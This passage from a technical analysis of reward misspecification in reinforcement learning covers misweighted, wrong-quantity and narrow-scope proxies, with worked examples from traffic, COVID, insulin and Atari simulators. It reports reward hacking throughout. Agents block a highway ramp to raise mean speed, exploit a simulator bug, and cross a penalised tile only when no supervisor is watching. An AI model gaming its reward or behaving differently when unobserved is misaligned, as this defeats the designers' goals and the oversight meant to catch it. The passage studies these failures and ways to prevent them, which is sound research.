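| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the intermediate step | −1 | 5 |

The proxy's best policy is now the worst one available. A much smaller reward for the step would have the same effect. If the step gives a reward of x, each lap earns x + 100 over 102 time steps, so staying at the step is better whenever x > (x + 100)/102, which means x above about 0.99. The goal is worth more than a hundred times that amount, but the agent can reach it only once per lap. A reward of M/20 is enough whenever ε is below 1/19.

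Marklund and colleagues explain the switch geometrically. Each policy spends some long-run share of its time in each of the three states, and the shares for all policies form a triangle. A reward function points in some direction across the triangle, and the best policy is the corner farthest in that direction. When ε is small, the triangle is very flat, so a slight change in the reward's direction can move the optimum from one corner to another. This is why a change of weight moves the agent from B to C.

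Their theorem covers proxies that mix a state's reward with its value, meaning the future reward a person expects from being there. If β is value's share of the mixture, then for any fixed β above zero, the agent ends up at the step once M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof shows that when β is at least 0.1, M above 900 and ε below 1/30 are sufficient. The theorem applies only to the three-state example. For other environments, Marklund and colleagues point to two warning signs: the agent can't often revisit high-reward states, and it can easily revisit states that lead to high reward but have much lower reward than average themselves.

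Marklund and colleagues' real example comes from the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018 had to use a ladder on the way to a key. Its reward function, learned from human preferences, rewarded it for getting close to the key, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill saw something similar in the tomato gridworld after collecting 1,800 preferences. The true reward function rewards only the first visit to each tomato, but the learned one rewarded every entry into a tomato's cell, so the agent kept returning to one tomato. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their formal definition is probably too strict for learned rewards like these to meet exactly.

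### Whether a zero-weight term can be misweighted

If the three-state reward has one term for reaching the goal and another for the step penalty, a bonus for making progress is an extra term with a true weight of zero. It has no relative importance to misstate, so adding it is not misweighting. If the reward instead has one term for each state, the same error would count as misweighting, but it would change the weight on the intermediate step from −1 to 5, reversing the term's sign.

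The frontier argument gives a reason to exclude both versions. On both true terms, staying at the step is worse than always moving, since the agent never reaches the goal and incurs the penalty at every time step. No proxy that only reweighted the two true terms, keeping both weights positive, could make that policy the best. The example shows that adding a reward for progress can be disastrous, but it doesn't show that reweighting the true terms can be. Misweighting can still cause large losses, as policy C shows.

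The boundary is clearer in the definition than in behaviour. Suppose the intermediate step has a true reward of 0.5 per time step and the proxy gives it 1.5. This is ordinary misweighting, and the agent again stays at the step, but it earns a true reward of 0.5 instead of about 0.99. As the step's true reward shrinks towards zero, the loss of true reward grows smoothly towards the loss for a worthless step.

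Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method that lets designers reward progress without changing which policies are preferred. The usual form adds reward when the agent enters a promising state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so the agent gains nothing extra by waiting there.

The experimenter can also use the frontier to check a finished experiment. They record the unweighted total for each term, such as commute time and acceleration, and compare agents trained on the proxy with agents trained on the true reward. If the proxy is only misweighted, the agents trained on it should do better on at least one term whenever they do worse on another. If they do clearly worse on every term, the changed weight alone can't be responsible, and the experimenter should look for a training failure or for a term that was added or replaced in the proxy.

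## Building and testing proxies that measure the wrong quantity

If training finds the best policy for a misweighted reward, that policy can do worse on one of the designer's terms only by doing better on another. This is no longer guaranteed when the reward replaces a term with a different quantity. If a designer cares only about commute time but rewards speed, the best policy for speed can lengthen the commute without improving anything the designer cares about.

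To build a proxy that measures the wrong quantity, an experimenter replaces one quantity in the true reward with another that tracks it under ordinary behaviour. The other terms stay the same, and the experimenter rescales the new quantity so that its effective weight changes as little as possible. The experimenter then runs a base policy, such as a model of human driving, to check that the two rewards correlate. Next, the experimenter trains and scores agents as for a misweighted proxy, and also scores the base policy to see whether training on the proxy was worse than keeping the base policy.

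*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* labels four of its nine proxies as ontological. The true reward fell as networks grew for three of the four, and the drop was a phase transition for two of those, one in traffic and one in COVID.

### Speed in place of commute time

In the merge network, Pan and colleagues found that small models learned to merge the self-driving cars onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger models learned to stop the self-driving cars so that they never merged. The highway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow for merging traffic, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

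Both averages can rise together. As a hypothetical example, suppose twenty highway cars and one ramp car each have 1,000 metres to travel, and the episode lasts 600 seconds.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each highway car | 24 m/s | 27 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Mean speed | 23.8 m/s | 25.7 m/s |
| Travel time of each highway car | 41.7 s | 37.0 s |
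| Travel time of the ramp car | 50 s | 600 s, when the episode ends |
| Mean commute time | 42 s | 64 s |

Stopping the ramp car raises the speed of each of twenty highway cars by 3 m/s and lowers the ramp car's by 20 m/s, so total speed rises by 40 m/s. It also saves the highway cars about 93 seconds in total, but delays the ramp car by 550 seconds.

The two measures disagree because travel time is distance divided by speed, so it grows without limit as speed nears zero. Over 1,000 metres, a car that slows from 24 to 23 m/s adds 1.8 seconds to its trip, while one that slows from 2 to 1 m/s adds 500 seconds. Either change in one car lowers the mean speed of the 21 cars by the same 0.05 m/s. The table shows 600 seconds only because the simulation stops counting there.

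The same arithmetic explains why speed seems a sensible proxy in ordinary traffic. Mean commute time equals the distance divided by the harmonic mean of the cars' speeds (one over the average of 1/speed). When all the cars travel at similar speeds, the harmonic mean is very close to the ordinary mean. In the merging case, the harmonic mean is 23.77 m/s and the ordinary mean is 23.81 m/s. When the ramp car stops, the ordinary mean rises but the harmonic mean falls to zero. A designer who could measure only speeds could have avoided much of the problem by using the harmonic mean, perhaps with a small floor on each car's measured speed so that one brief halt doesn't dominate the reward.

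Whether blocking the ramp raises the proxy reward depends on how busy the highway is. If n highway cars each gain g m/s, total speed rises when n × g exceeds the 20 m/s the ramp car loses. With twenty cars, a gain of more than 1 m/s each is enough. With five cars gaining 3 m/s each, the total gain is 15 m/s, and an agent trained on speed would do better to merge. An experimenter who tested this proxy on a quiet road might find nothing wrong with it.

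Episode length also matters. In this example, stopping the ramp car raises mean commute time only if the car waits more than about 143 seconds. If the simulation ended sooner and counted the car's wait up to that point as its travel time, blocking the ramp would increase the true reward as well as the proxy.

An experimenter can check for this kind of failure before training by writing the suspect policy by hand. A ramp car that stops is easy to program, and comparing its scores with those of a car that merges would show that the two rewards rank these behaviors in opposite orders. This check only catches failures the experimenter has thought of, so it doesn't replace training.

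### Political cost, insulin cost and a pacifist jet

The COVID proxy omits political cost but keeps the terms for health and the economy. Pan and colleagues found that a larger policy network tightened restrictions much sooner than a smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger network did better on the two concerns the proxy covers. However, tight restrictions may cause unrest when the public sees few signs of infection. Whether the larger network's policy was a failure therefore depends heavily on the formula for political cost. Someone who thought the formula exaggerated the risk of unrest could reasonably prefer that policy.

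When the researchers gave agents better information by increasing random testing in the simulated population, the true reward of agents trained on this proxy also fell slightly, while their proxy reward stayed about the same.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, who reused the proxy in 2025, describe a cruder policy that keeps restrictions high even when infections are low, rather than acting early and keeping average restrictions low. Both policies would incur political costs. When a proxy omits a term, an agent can lose true reward in several ways, and which one it learns may depend on the details of training.

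In the insulin task, the 2022 study trained the agent to minimise a medical risk score that reflects how likely the patient is to suffer a dangerous episode of low blood sugar. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment for a patient who would choose the cheapest plan. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall.

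At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. A treatment plan that uses ten extra units a day costs an extra $3.20 a day and breaks even only if it prevents a visit about every 420 days. If insulin were cheaper, the same doses could count as a success. The study recorded no phase transition for this proxy, so it was the only one of the study's five misaligned proxies that failed gradually.

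In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, and the proxy rewarded what the study calls a "pacifist run", in which the jet survives while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, fired less and survived much longer. They scored points as they passed checkpoints, probably by shooting the bridges that block the river, since the game's documentation lists points only for destroying things. Rewarding the wrong quantity did no harm in this game because surviving was a good way to score.

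Some agents, though, exploited a bug that holds the jet at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running. They earned a high proxy reward for surviving without firing, but presumably scored poorly, since a jet that never moves can't reach a checkpoint. The study still lists this proxy as causing no misalignment because the true reward did not fall as networks grew. An experimenter who looked only at that trend would have missed the bug.

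### Why speed correlates with the true reward in one study and against it in another

Agents in the 2022 study hacked some proxies that were clearly positively correlated with the true reward across runs. The correlation was lower for trained policies than for early ones, but usually still high. Agents did not hack the most strongly correlated proxies, and reward hacking was greatest when the proxy was speed in the merge network, the only one with a negative correlation.

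Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for speed under human-like driving. To see how both results can be right, suppose that mean speed varies for two reasons. Congestion, c, slows everyone down, and blocking the ramp, b, speeds up the highway. If we measure each by how much it changes mean speed, then apart from a constant:

speed = b − c

Both congestion and blocking lengthen the average commute. If we measure the true reward in units of the commute time lost when congestion lowers mean speed by 1 m/s, then

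true reward = −c − kb

where k is the commute time lost for each 1 m/s that blocking adds to mean speed, in the same units. If b and c vary independently, the covariance of the two rewards, which has the same sign as their correlation, is

Var(c) − k × Var(b).

In the example with 21 cars, blocking the ramp adds 1.9 m/s to mean speed and 22 seconds to the mean commute. Congestion that lowered mean speed by 1.9 m/s would add less than 4 seconds, so k is about 6. The correlation becomes negative once the variance due to blocking exceeds a sixth of the variance due to congestion.

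Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so under human-like driving nearly all the variation comes from congestion and the correlation is positive. A trained policy that blocks the ramp in some runs and merges in others adds a lot of variation from blocking. A barely trained policy could do the same by accident if its cars stalled on the ramp for different lengths of time.

The 2022 study compared whole runs instead of single moments, which also makes a negative correlation more likely. Brief changes in congestion tend to average out over a run, but a car that stays parked affects the rest of its run, so Var(c) shrinks more than Var(b).

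The correlation between the proxy and true rewards under a trained policy shows whether speed still tracks commute time, but computing it requires the true reward, which designers don't have outside a simulator.

### Rerunning three cases against a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues reran the traffic, COVID and insulin cases, training five times for each. They reported the median true reward for each case and compared it with the base policy's. Higher is better, so negative rewards closer to zero are smaller losses.

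| Case | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward | Loss from the proxy ÷ gain from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 41 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 1.8 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 18 |

The rewards in the three simulators have different units, so the raw losses aren't comparable. The last column divides the loss from training on the proxy by the gain from training on the true reward, both measured from the base policy. By this measure, training on the wrong quantity did far more damage in the traffic simulator than in the COVID one. The traffic figure would probably change with episode length, since commute time keeps growing while the cars wait.

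The insulin row reverses the 2022 pair, with the patient's health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. Neither measure worked well as a substitute for the other, but the two results are not replications of each other, because using health as the proxy led to expensive treatment and using cost led to dangerous treatment.

The three failures show what can happen when these proxies are strongly optimised, but they are little evidence of how often it happens. Laidlaw and colleagues chose training settings partly to ensure that reward hacking occurred, because they wanted to test ways of preventing it. They also used one network design per case, so their results can't confirm the phase transitions. But their agents started from the base policies in these three cases, and the cars still learned to block the ramp even though they began with human-like driving.

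They then trained agents on the same proxies with a penalty for departing from the base policy. The reasoning starts by rescaling both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. If their correlation there is r, then

R̃ = rR + √(1 − r²) Z

where R̃ is the proxy, R is the true reward, and Z is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. An agent can raise the proxy through R, which is what the designer wants, or through Z, which is not. The average of Z under a new policy can't exceed √χ², where χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. Writing J for the average reward of the new policy gives

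J(R) ≥ [J(R̃) − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

Suppose r is 0.6 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least a third of a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the true reward could have fallen by as much as one standard deviation. If the new policy reaches situations that the base policy never reaches, such as a car parked permanently on the ramp, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

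With the best χ² penalty in each case, the true reward was −1.15 thousand for traffic, −10.68 for COVID and −47.6 thousand for insulin. All three beat the base policy, so even a proxy that fails badly can contain useful information about how to improve on ordinary behaviour. But these are best-case figures because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the penalty's strength was chosen using the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have.

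The penalty had to cover the situations a policy leads to as well as its individual actions. In the insulin case, giving slightly less insulin at each step can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range over thousands of steps. Penalising only differences in dosing left the true reward no better than under the base policy.

Traffic and insulin also responded differently as the penalty grew stronger. In traffic, the median true reward rose from −54.35 thousand to −1.35 thousand with one doubling of the penalty, though results at the higher strength varied widely between training runs. For insulin, it improved more gradually, from −164 thousand to −127, −93, −55 and −47.5 thousand, as the penalty became twenty times stronger. This difference makes sense because a car either merges or blocks the ramp, while an agent can reduce insulin a little at a time.

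### Later experiments with the same environments

Researchers have since used these proxies to test ways of repairing a reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill kept the proxy and learned a correction to add to it. Their method pairs runs of the current agent with runs of a reference policy, and a simulated judge uses the true reward to pick the better run in each pair. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the reward for the worse run over raising it for the better one.

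That preference suits the speed proxy, which gives too much reward to a blocked ramp. It suits the insulin proxy less well, because a cost-based reward also penalises treatment that keeps the patient healthy. The repaired rewards still produced agents that beat the reference policy in every environment, but in the insulin case, longer training eventually made the patient's health worse again. The judge was also more reliable than people are likely to be, since its judgements came from the true reward with some random noise.

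Liu and colleagues trained agents to do well under the worst reward that still correlates with the proxy to a chosen degree. One version considers every such reward, and another only those that are weighted sums of the proxy's own terms. The second version lost some of its advantage when they tested it on rewards built from the true reward's terms, some of which the proxy omits. Guarding against wrong weights on a proxy's existing terms therefore gives limited protection when the designer has measured the wrong thing.

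Other researchers use the simulators as ordinary control problems. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) compares policies designed by a language model with policies trained by PPO, using reward functions from the 2022 study. The language model's policies earned substantially higher returns in the traffic and insulin environments within the same simulation budget. Interpreting such a result requires knowing which of the 2022 study's rewards the agents were maximising, because a policy rewarded for speed could earn a higher return by blocking a ramp.

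In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill went further by using two of the 2022 study's rewards in each environment as the true reward, each in a separate task. One insulin task uses health risk as the true reward, while the other prioritises treatment cost and the risk of death. In one traffic task, the true reward is mean speed alone, so a policy that raised mean speed by blocking the ramp would score well, although the 2022 study counted the same behaviour as a failure.

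## Building and testing proxies that cover only part of the domain

A reward that measures the right quantity and gives it the right weight can still train a harmful policy if it measures that quantity in too few places. To build such a proxy, an experimenter keeps every term and weight of the true reward but computes them over only some of the places, times or cases that matter. All the terms should cover the same subset, because otherwise the proxy is also misweighted. For example, if delay counts only near a junction while acceleration counts on every road, acceleration has more influence than it does in the true reward.

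The experimenter then trains and scores agents the same way as for a misweighted proxy, but also records a separate total for the part of the domain the proxy doesn't cover, because any damage should show up there.

### How costs move to unmeasured places

Suppose a city wants to minimise total delay but has sensors only on its main road. It trains a traffic-light controller on the sensor data, and the controller learns to hold cars on the side streets so that the main road flows freely.

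| Delay in vehicle-minutes | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored road | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Unmonitored streets | 20 | 140 | +120 |
| Total | 120 | 180 | +60 |

The proxy reward improves by 60 and the true reward worsens by 60, because each vehicle-minute saved on the main road adds two on the side streets. If delay on the side streets had risen only to 50, the total would have fallen to 90 and the restricted reward would have worked. How much delay the controller can push onto the side streets matters more than their share of the delay before training, which was only a sixth and could have made leaving them out look reasonable.

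The restricted reward gives the side streets a weight of zero, so the earlier bound for misweighted costs still applies, and the loss of true reward can't exceed the extra delay on those streets. But the agent may no longer end up on the trade-off frontier. If two policies do equally well on the main road, the agent has no reason to prefer the one with less delay elsewhere, so it may cause delay that benefits nobody.

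Ramp meters, the traffic lights that control how fast cars join a highway, involve the same trade-off. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Ramp Metering*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) simulated a highway between two Chinese cities. Without a meter, no queue formed on the ramp, and the median travel time on the highway peaked at 4.25 minutes. A standard controller cut that peak to 3.75 minutes, but the upper quartile of the ramp queue reached 126 metres. An agent whose reward counted both speed at the merge and queue length reduced these figures to 3.4 minutes and 67 metres. Measurements of the highway alone would have missed both queues. The agent also used video and a different control method, so the wider reward may not explain all of the improvement.

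*Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward that covers the merge, the highway on either side of it and the ramp. It adds a steep penalty once the queue fills more than 90% of the ramp. The other terms don't measure cars waiting on the streets that lead to the ramp, so the penalty discourages the agent from pushing the queue onto those streets.

Designers of city traffic lights face this problem when they reward each junction separately. *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2026) rewards each junction for its own traffic, and warns that a junction can release its cars into a congested area downstream. *CityLight* (2024) tries to prevent this by adding the average reward of the neighbouring junctions to each junction's own reward, with an adjustable weight.

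A wind turbine that faces directly into the wind maximises its own power but disturbs the flow to the turbines behind it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) describes this approach as generally suboptimal for the whole farm. In *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), trained agents produced more power across the farm than a greedy controller, which points every turbine into the wind. Because the greedy controller follows a fixed rule, the comparison doesn't show what an agent would learn from a reward that covers only one turbine.

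### Speed near the merge

The only scope proxy in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* rewards velocity near the highway merge. The true reward fell as the networks grew, with a phase transition. But this proxy also replaces commute time with velocity, and rewarding velocity on all roads had the same two effects. The narrow domain may therefore have contributed nothing to the failure.

The paper doesn't give the length of the monitored stretch or describe how the cars behaved under this proxy. Measuring speed on only one stretch could add a problem of its own. Suppose ten cars pass through the stretch at 20 m/s and an eleventh joins them at 5 m/s, for a mean speed of 18.6 m/s. If the eleventh car stops just outside the stretch instead, it drops out of the average, which rises to 20 m/s. The narrow reward would therefore favor stopping the car, whereas a reward covering all roads would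 count its speed as zero and fall to 18.2 m/s.

Pan and colleagues' anomaly detection results hint that the two velocity proxies led to different behaviour. Each detector compares a policy's actions with those of a trusted small network. For the scope proxy, which was tested with 16 policies, 9 of them problematic, the two detectors that average the difference over a run each gave a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one 74.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector based on the range of differences did so 57.1% of the time. For velocity on all roads, the range detector did best, at 71.4%, and the averaging detectors reached only 52.7% and 55.4%. This is weak evidence, because there were so few policies and the trusted network was different for each proxy.

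### Separating a narrow domain from a wrong quantity

As noted earlier, separating the two errors takes four rewards:

| | Measured on all roads | Measured only near the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Commute time | True reward | Scope error alone |
| Velocity | Wrong quantity alone | Both errors |

In the top-right cell, which is missing from the 2022 study, the reward would count only the time each car spends in the monitored stretch. The experimenter would train agents of several sizes on each reward and score them all on commute time over all roads. The top row shows the effect of narrowing the domain when the reward measures the right quantity, and the bottom row shows the effect when it already measures the wrong one. If the two effects differ, the errors interact.

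Before training any new agents, the experimenter could take those trained on velocity near the merge and score them on velocity over all roads. If they do worse than agents trained on that wider measure, narrowing the domain has caused harm even when performance is judged only by velocity, the quantity the proxy measures.

The experimenter could also expand the monitored area in steps to find how much coverage is enough. In the city example, suppose sensors cover a fraction f of the side streets and the extra delay is spread evenly across all side streets. The measured change in delay is then −60 + 120f, so the controller stops gaining from its strategy once sensors cover half the side streets. This estimate is too low if the controller can concentrate the delay on streets without sensors.

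### Experiments that leave out cars or cases

Few reinforcement-learning experiments outside language models restrict a reward's domain and change nothing else. One that comes close also uses a highway merge. In the simulation built by Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic*, a human-driven car tries to join a highway, and self-driving cars already there can make room for it. Each self-driving car's reward is

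R = cos φ × (its own performance) + sin φ × (the summed performance of the other vehicles it observes).

At φ = 0, only the car's own performance counts. At φ = π/4, the cosine and sine are both about 0.71, so every observed vehicle counts equally and the common factor only rescales the reward. Comparing the two settings therefore tests almost only the reward's scope, meaning which vehicles it covers. There were fewer crashes and traffic flowed better overall when the self-driving cars trained on the wider reward.

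Toghi and colleagues compared two rewards because they wanted to encourage considerate driving. They did not test how a flawed reward behaves as agents become more capable. Angles between 0 and π/4 would give the other vehicles a reduced weight, gradually turning the scope error into a misweighting. A follow-up, *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), set out to test whether some angle between 0 and π/2 both reduces crashes and increases successful merges.

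Results from traffic lights are more mixed. *Intelligent Coordination among Multiple Traffic Intersections Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tewari, Bidawatka and colleagues, 2019) simulated four junctions in Bengaluru. The narrow reward depended on whether traffic density fell at the agent's own junction. The wider one averaged that reward with the mean over all four junctions, so an agent's own junction counted five times as much as each of the others. With one agent running all four junctions, the wider reward cut average delay by 38%. With a separate agent at each junction, it helped at first, but after about 1,500 simulated seconds the delay was similar to the delay with fixed 60-second signals. Widening the domain makes each agent's reward depend partly on what the others do, which may make it harder to learn from.

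In a gridworld from Leike and colleagues, the agent can reach its goal by a short path across a yellow tile or by a longer detour. The true reward always subtracts 30 points for stepping on the tile, but the proxy reward does so only when a supervisor is present, which happens at random in half the episodes. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the short path without a supervisor earns 47 points of proxy reward and 17 of true reward, while the detour earns roughly 40 of each.

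An agent that takes the short path only when unsupervised therefore averages about 43.5 on the proxy and 28.5 on the true reward, while one that always takes the detour averages 40 on both. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, using 20 random seeds and a million steps per run. The agents learned to collect the proxy reward but did poorly on the true one. Çağatan and Zhao gave the task to language models without training them on it. The models crossed the tile whether or not the supervisor was there, so their low true scores don't show that they were exploiting the supervisor's absence.

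The agent can exploit the missing penalty only because it observes whether the supervisor is present. If it couldn't see this, the short path would incur an average of 15 points in penalties to save about 7 points in steps, so the detour would be better. With these numbers, the detour would still be better if only about a quarter of episodes were supervised. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this reason. A designer who can't measure everything can therefore limit the damage by making it hard for the agent to tell which cases are measured.

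### Rewards that cover only part of the time

Ending an episode at a fixed time creates a scope error if the designer also cares about what happens afterwards. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a minimal example. At each step, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1 point, and the agent loses 1 point for every later step in the trap. The best policy is to jump on the last step, for a total of 1. If the real task continued for another 100 steps, the same jump would bring the total to −99. The agent can time the jump only if it knows when the episode ends. Without a clock, its best policy is to stay where it is.

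Pardo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. Agents that could observe the time remaining in a 300-step episode learned to throw themselves forward just before the end. This gained a little distance, but they would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

Training on short episodes doesn't always create a scope error in time. Algorithms such as PPO estimate how much reward is still to come from each state, and a common mistake is to set that estimate to zero when time runs out. Pardo and colleagues kept the estimate instead, and a Hopper agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. They also trained agents in 50-step episodes to push a cube to a series of targets, then tested them over 1,000 steps. The corrected version reached far more targets than standard PPO. An experimenter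 who wants to create a scope error in time therefore has to shorten the episode and also check how the algorithm handles the cut-off.

A discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, so it is closer to a misweighting across time steps than to a scope error. In practice it can act like a cut-off, because at γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only about 0.00004 of its value. In an example from *Reward Tweaking* (2020), one option gives a reward of 0.5 on each of two steps, and the other gives 0 and then 2. The agent prefers the second option when 2γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, or γ > 1/3. Below that, it chooses the first option and receives a total of 1 instead of 2.

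*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) measures how much a short horizon reduces engagement in a simulated recommender that offers users three items at a time. One version maximised immediate engagement (γ = 0) and the others maximised engagement over the whole session (γ = 1). Average engagement per session was 159.2 with random recommendations, 166.3 with the short-horizon version and 174.6 with the best long-horizon version. Part of the gap between the last two comes from better methods of choosing the three items together. When the short-horizon version and one of the long-horizon algorithms used the same selection method, the long-horizon algorithm averaged 168.4 or 172.1, depending on the method. The narrow reward led to less engagement than was possible but still beat random recommendations, so this was not a case of reward hacking.

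A shorter horizon can raise the true reward. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) found that lower discount factors improved final performance on tasks of up to 2,000 steps, although the goal was the undiscounted total reward. Discounting makes training more stable, which can outweigh the error it adds to the reward. *MONA* (2025) shortens the horizon to a single step so that agents don't learn multi-step reward hacks. It relies on an overseer's approval to account for longer-term consequences.

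## Judging which types fail suddenly and which fail gradually

The only scope proxy in the 2022 study failed suddenly as the networks grew, while three of the four misweighted proxies did not fail at all. A reader might conclude that measuring reward over too narrow a domain is more dangerous than weighting its terms wrongly.

| Type | Proxies | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell with a phase transition |
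|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological mismatch | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Insulin dosing is the one case where the true reward fell without a phase transition.

### Why nine proxies can't show a pattern

One of the four misweighted proxies led to misalignment, compared with four of the other five. Fisher's exact test, which the 2022 study did not run, gives the probability of a split at least this unlikely if type made no difference. There are 126 ways to choose which four of the nine proxies are labeled misweighted, and 26 of them produce a split at least as unlikely as the observed one, so the two-sided p is about 0.21. Phase transitions occurred with one of the four misweighted proxies and three of the other five, which gives a p of about 0.52.

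With so few proxies, the test could detect only a nearly perfect separation. If no misweighted proxy had failed and all the others had, p would be 0.008. Even with twice as many proxies in the observed proportions, p would be 0.054. The test also treats the nine proxies as independent, although several share a simulator and a training algorithm.

There is even less evidence about which types fail suddenly and which fail gradually, because only one of the five failures was gradual. It was an ontological mismatch, but three of the five failures were of that type, so there was a 60% chance of this even if type made no difference.

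The simulator predicts which proxies had phase transitions better than the type of misspecification does. Three of the four traffic proxies had a phase transition, compared with one of the five others (p of about 0.21). The scope proxy was a traffic proxy, so its result could reflect the highway as much as the narrow domain. The type labels are also open to dispute, and counting the COVID omission as a misweighting raises the two p-values for type to 0.52 and 1.

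*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a critical phase transition as models scale and training gets stricter. Five of the nine proxies in the 2022 study had no phase transition as networks grew, so an experimenter shouldn't assume one will appear.

### Varying something other than network size

The verdicts in the table apply only to network size. Pan and colleagues changed the width and depth of the policy network and of the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator. Pan and colleagues tested the other three kinds of optimization power on one proxy each, so they reported results for 12 of the 36 possible pairings.

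| What increased | Proxy | Proxy reward | True reward | Result when network size increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Riverraid, rough movement penalised too lightly (misweighting) | Rose | Rose, then fell | No misalignment |
| Action resolution | Merge network, speed for commute time (ontological) | About the same | Fell | Phase transition |
| Random testing | COVID, no political cost (ontological) | About the same | Fell slightly | Phase transition |

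The Riverraid proxy looks harmless when network size varies but harmful when training time varies. If a fall in true reward in either sweep counts as a failure, two of the four misweighted proxies failed instead of one, and nobody tested the other two supposedly harmless proxies by varying training time. The two Riverraid results may not concern exactly the same pair of rewards, though. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* describes the true reward in the training-time sweep as staying alive while moving smoothly, but its summary gives the Riverraid objective as scoring points while moving smoothly.

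Both results could be right even if the rewards were identical. A training sweep measures one agent throughout training, so it can show the peak in true reward. A size sweep compares agents at the end of training. If networks of every size have passed their peak by then, they may all score about equally badly, which would make the curve of true reward against size flat.

In the action-resolution sweep, rounding to steps of 1 turns an acceleration of 0.4 into 0 and 0.6 into 1, while steps of 0.1 leave both unchanged. Finer control left the proxy reward almost unchanged but lowered the true reward, and better testing had much the same effect in the COVID simulator. Neither result strictly fits the definition of reward hacking, which requires the proxy reward to rise. Perhaps several behaviours earn nearly the same proxy reward, and the extra capability changes which of them training finds.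 An engineer who could see only the proxy reward would not notice the drop in true reward.

The study labels phase transitions only for changes in network size. The true reward of agents trained on the COVID proxy dropped sharply with network size but only slightly with better testing, so whether a proxy fails suddenly depends on what is varied and can't be judged from the proxy alone, let alone from its type.

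### A harmless proxy with mostly problematic policies

The paper's summary of the nine proxies seems to contradict Polynomaly, its benchmark for anomaly detectors. The summary lists the proxy that penalises acceleration too lightly as harmless, but the benchmark labels 7 of 10 policies for "Traffic-Mer - misweighting" ("Mer" means the merge network) as problematic.

Two traffic proxies are misweighted, one for acceleration and one for lane changes, and the benchmark has one misweighting task for each road layout. Labels in the source of the paper's correlation plots help match the proxies to the layouts. Agents did not hack a highly correlated pair of rewards labelled "accel", but they did hack a pair labelled "bottle". If "bottle" means the bottleneck network, its misweighted proxy must be the one for lane changes, since that is the only misweighted proxy listed as causing misalignment.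 The merge task would then use the acceleration proxy. This evidence is indirect, but it supports the earlier identification by elimination.

Both can be right, because the benchmark's labels compare policies with one another and don't account for the trend with network size. Small networks may simply have driven badly.

The sizes of the trusted policies that the detectors use as a reference offer some support for this. For the acceleration proxy, the trusted policy's network has two hidden layers of 96 units, the largest of the five reference networks. For the speed proxy in the same road layout, it has a single layer of four units. We would expect a large reference network if the small ones performed poorly. The paper doesn't list the sizes of the problematic policies, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the task tests whether a detector can spot weak drivers rather than drivers that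 have hacked their reward.

### Why some falls are sharp

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains falls in true reward geometrically. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies make each policy a point in a solid with flat faces, which corresponds to the triangle in the three-state example. Each corner is a policy that never chooses at random, and each reward is again a direction.

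Training on a proxy pushes the point in the proxy's direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, both returns rise while the point moves through the interior. Eventually the point reaches a face and can only slide along it, which still raises the proxy return but may lower the true return.

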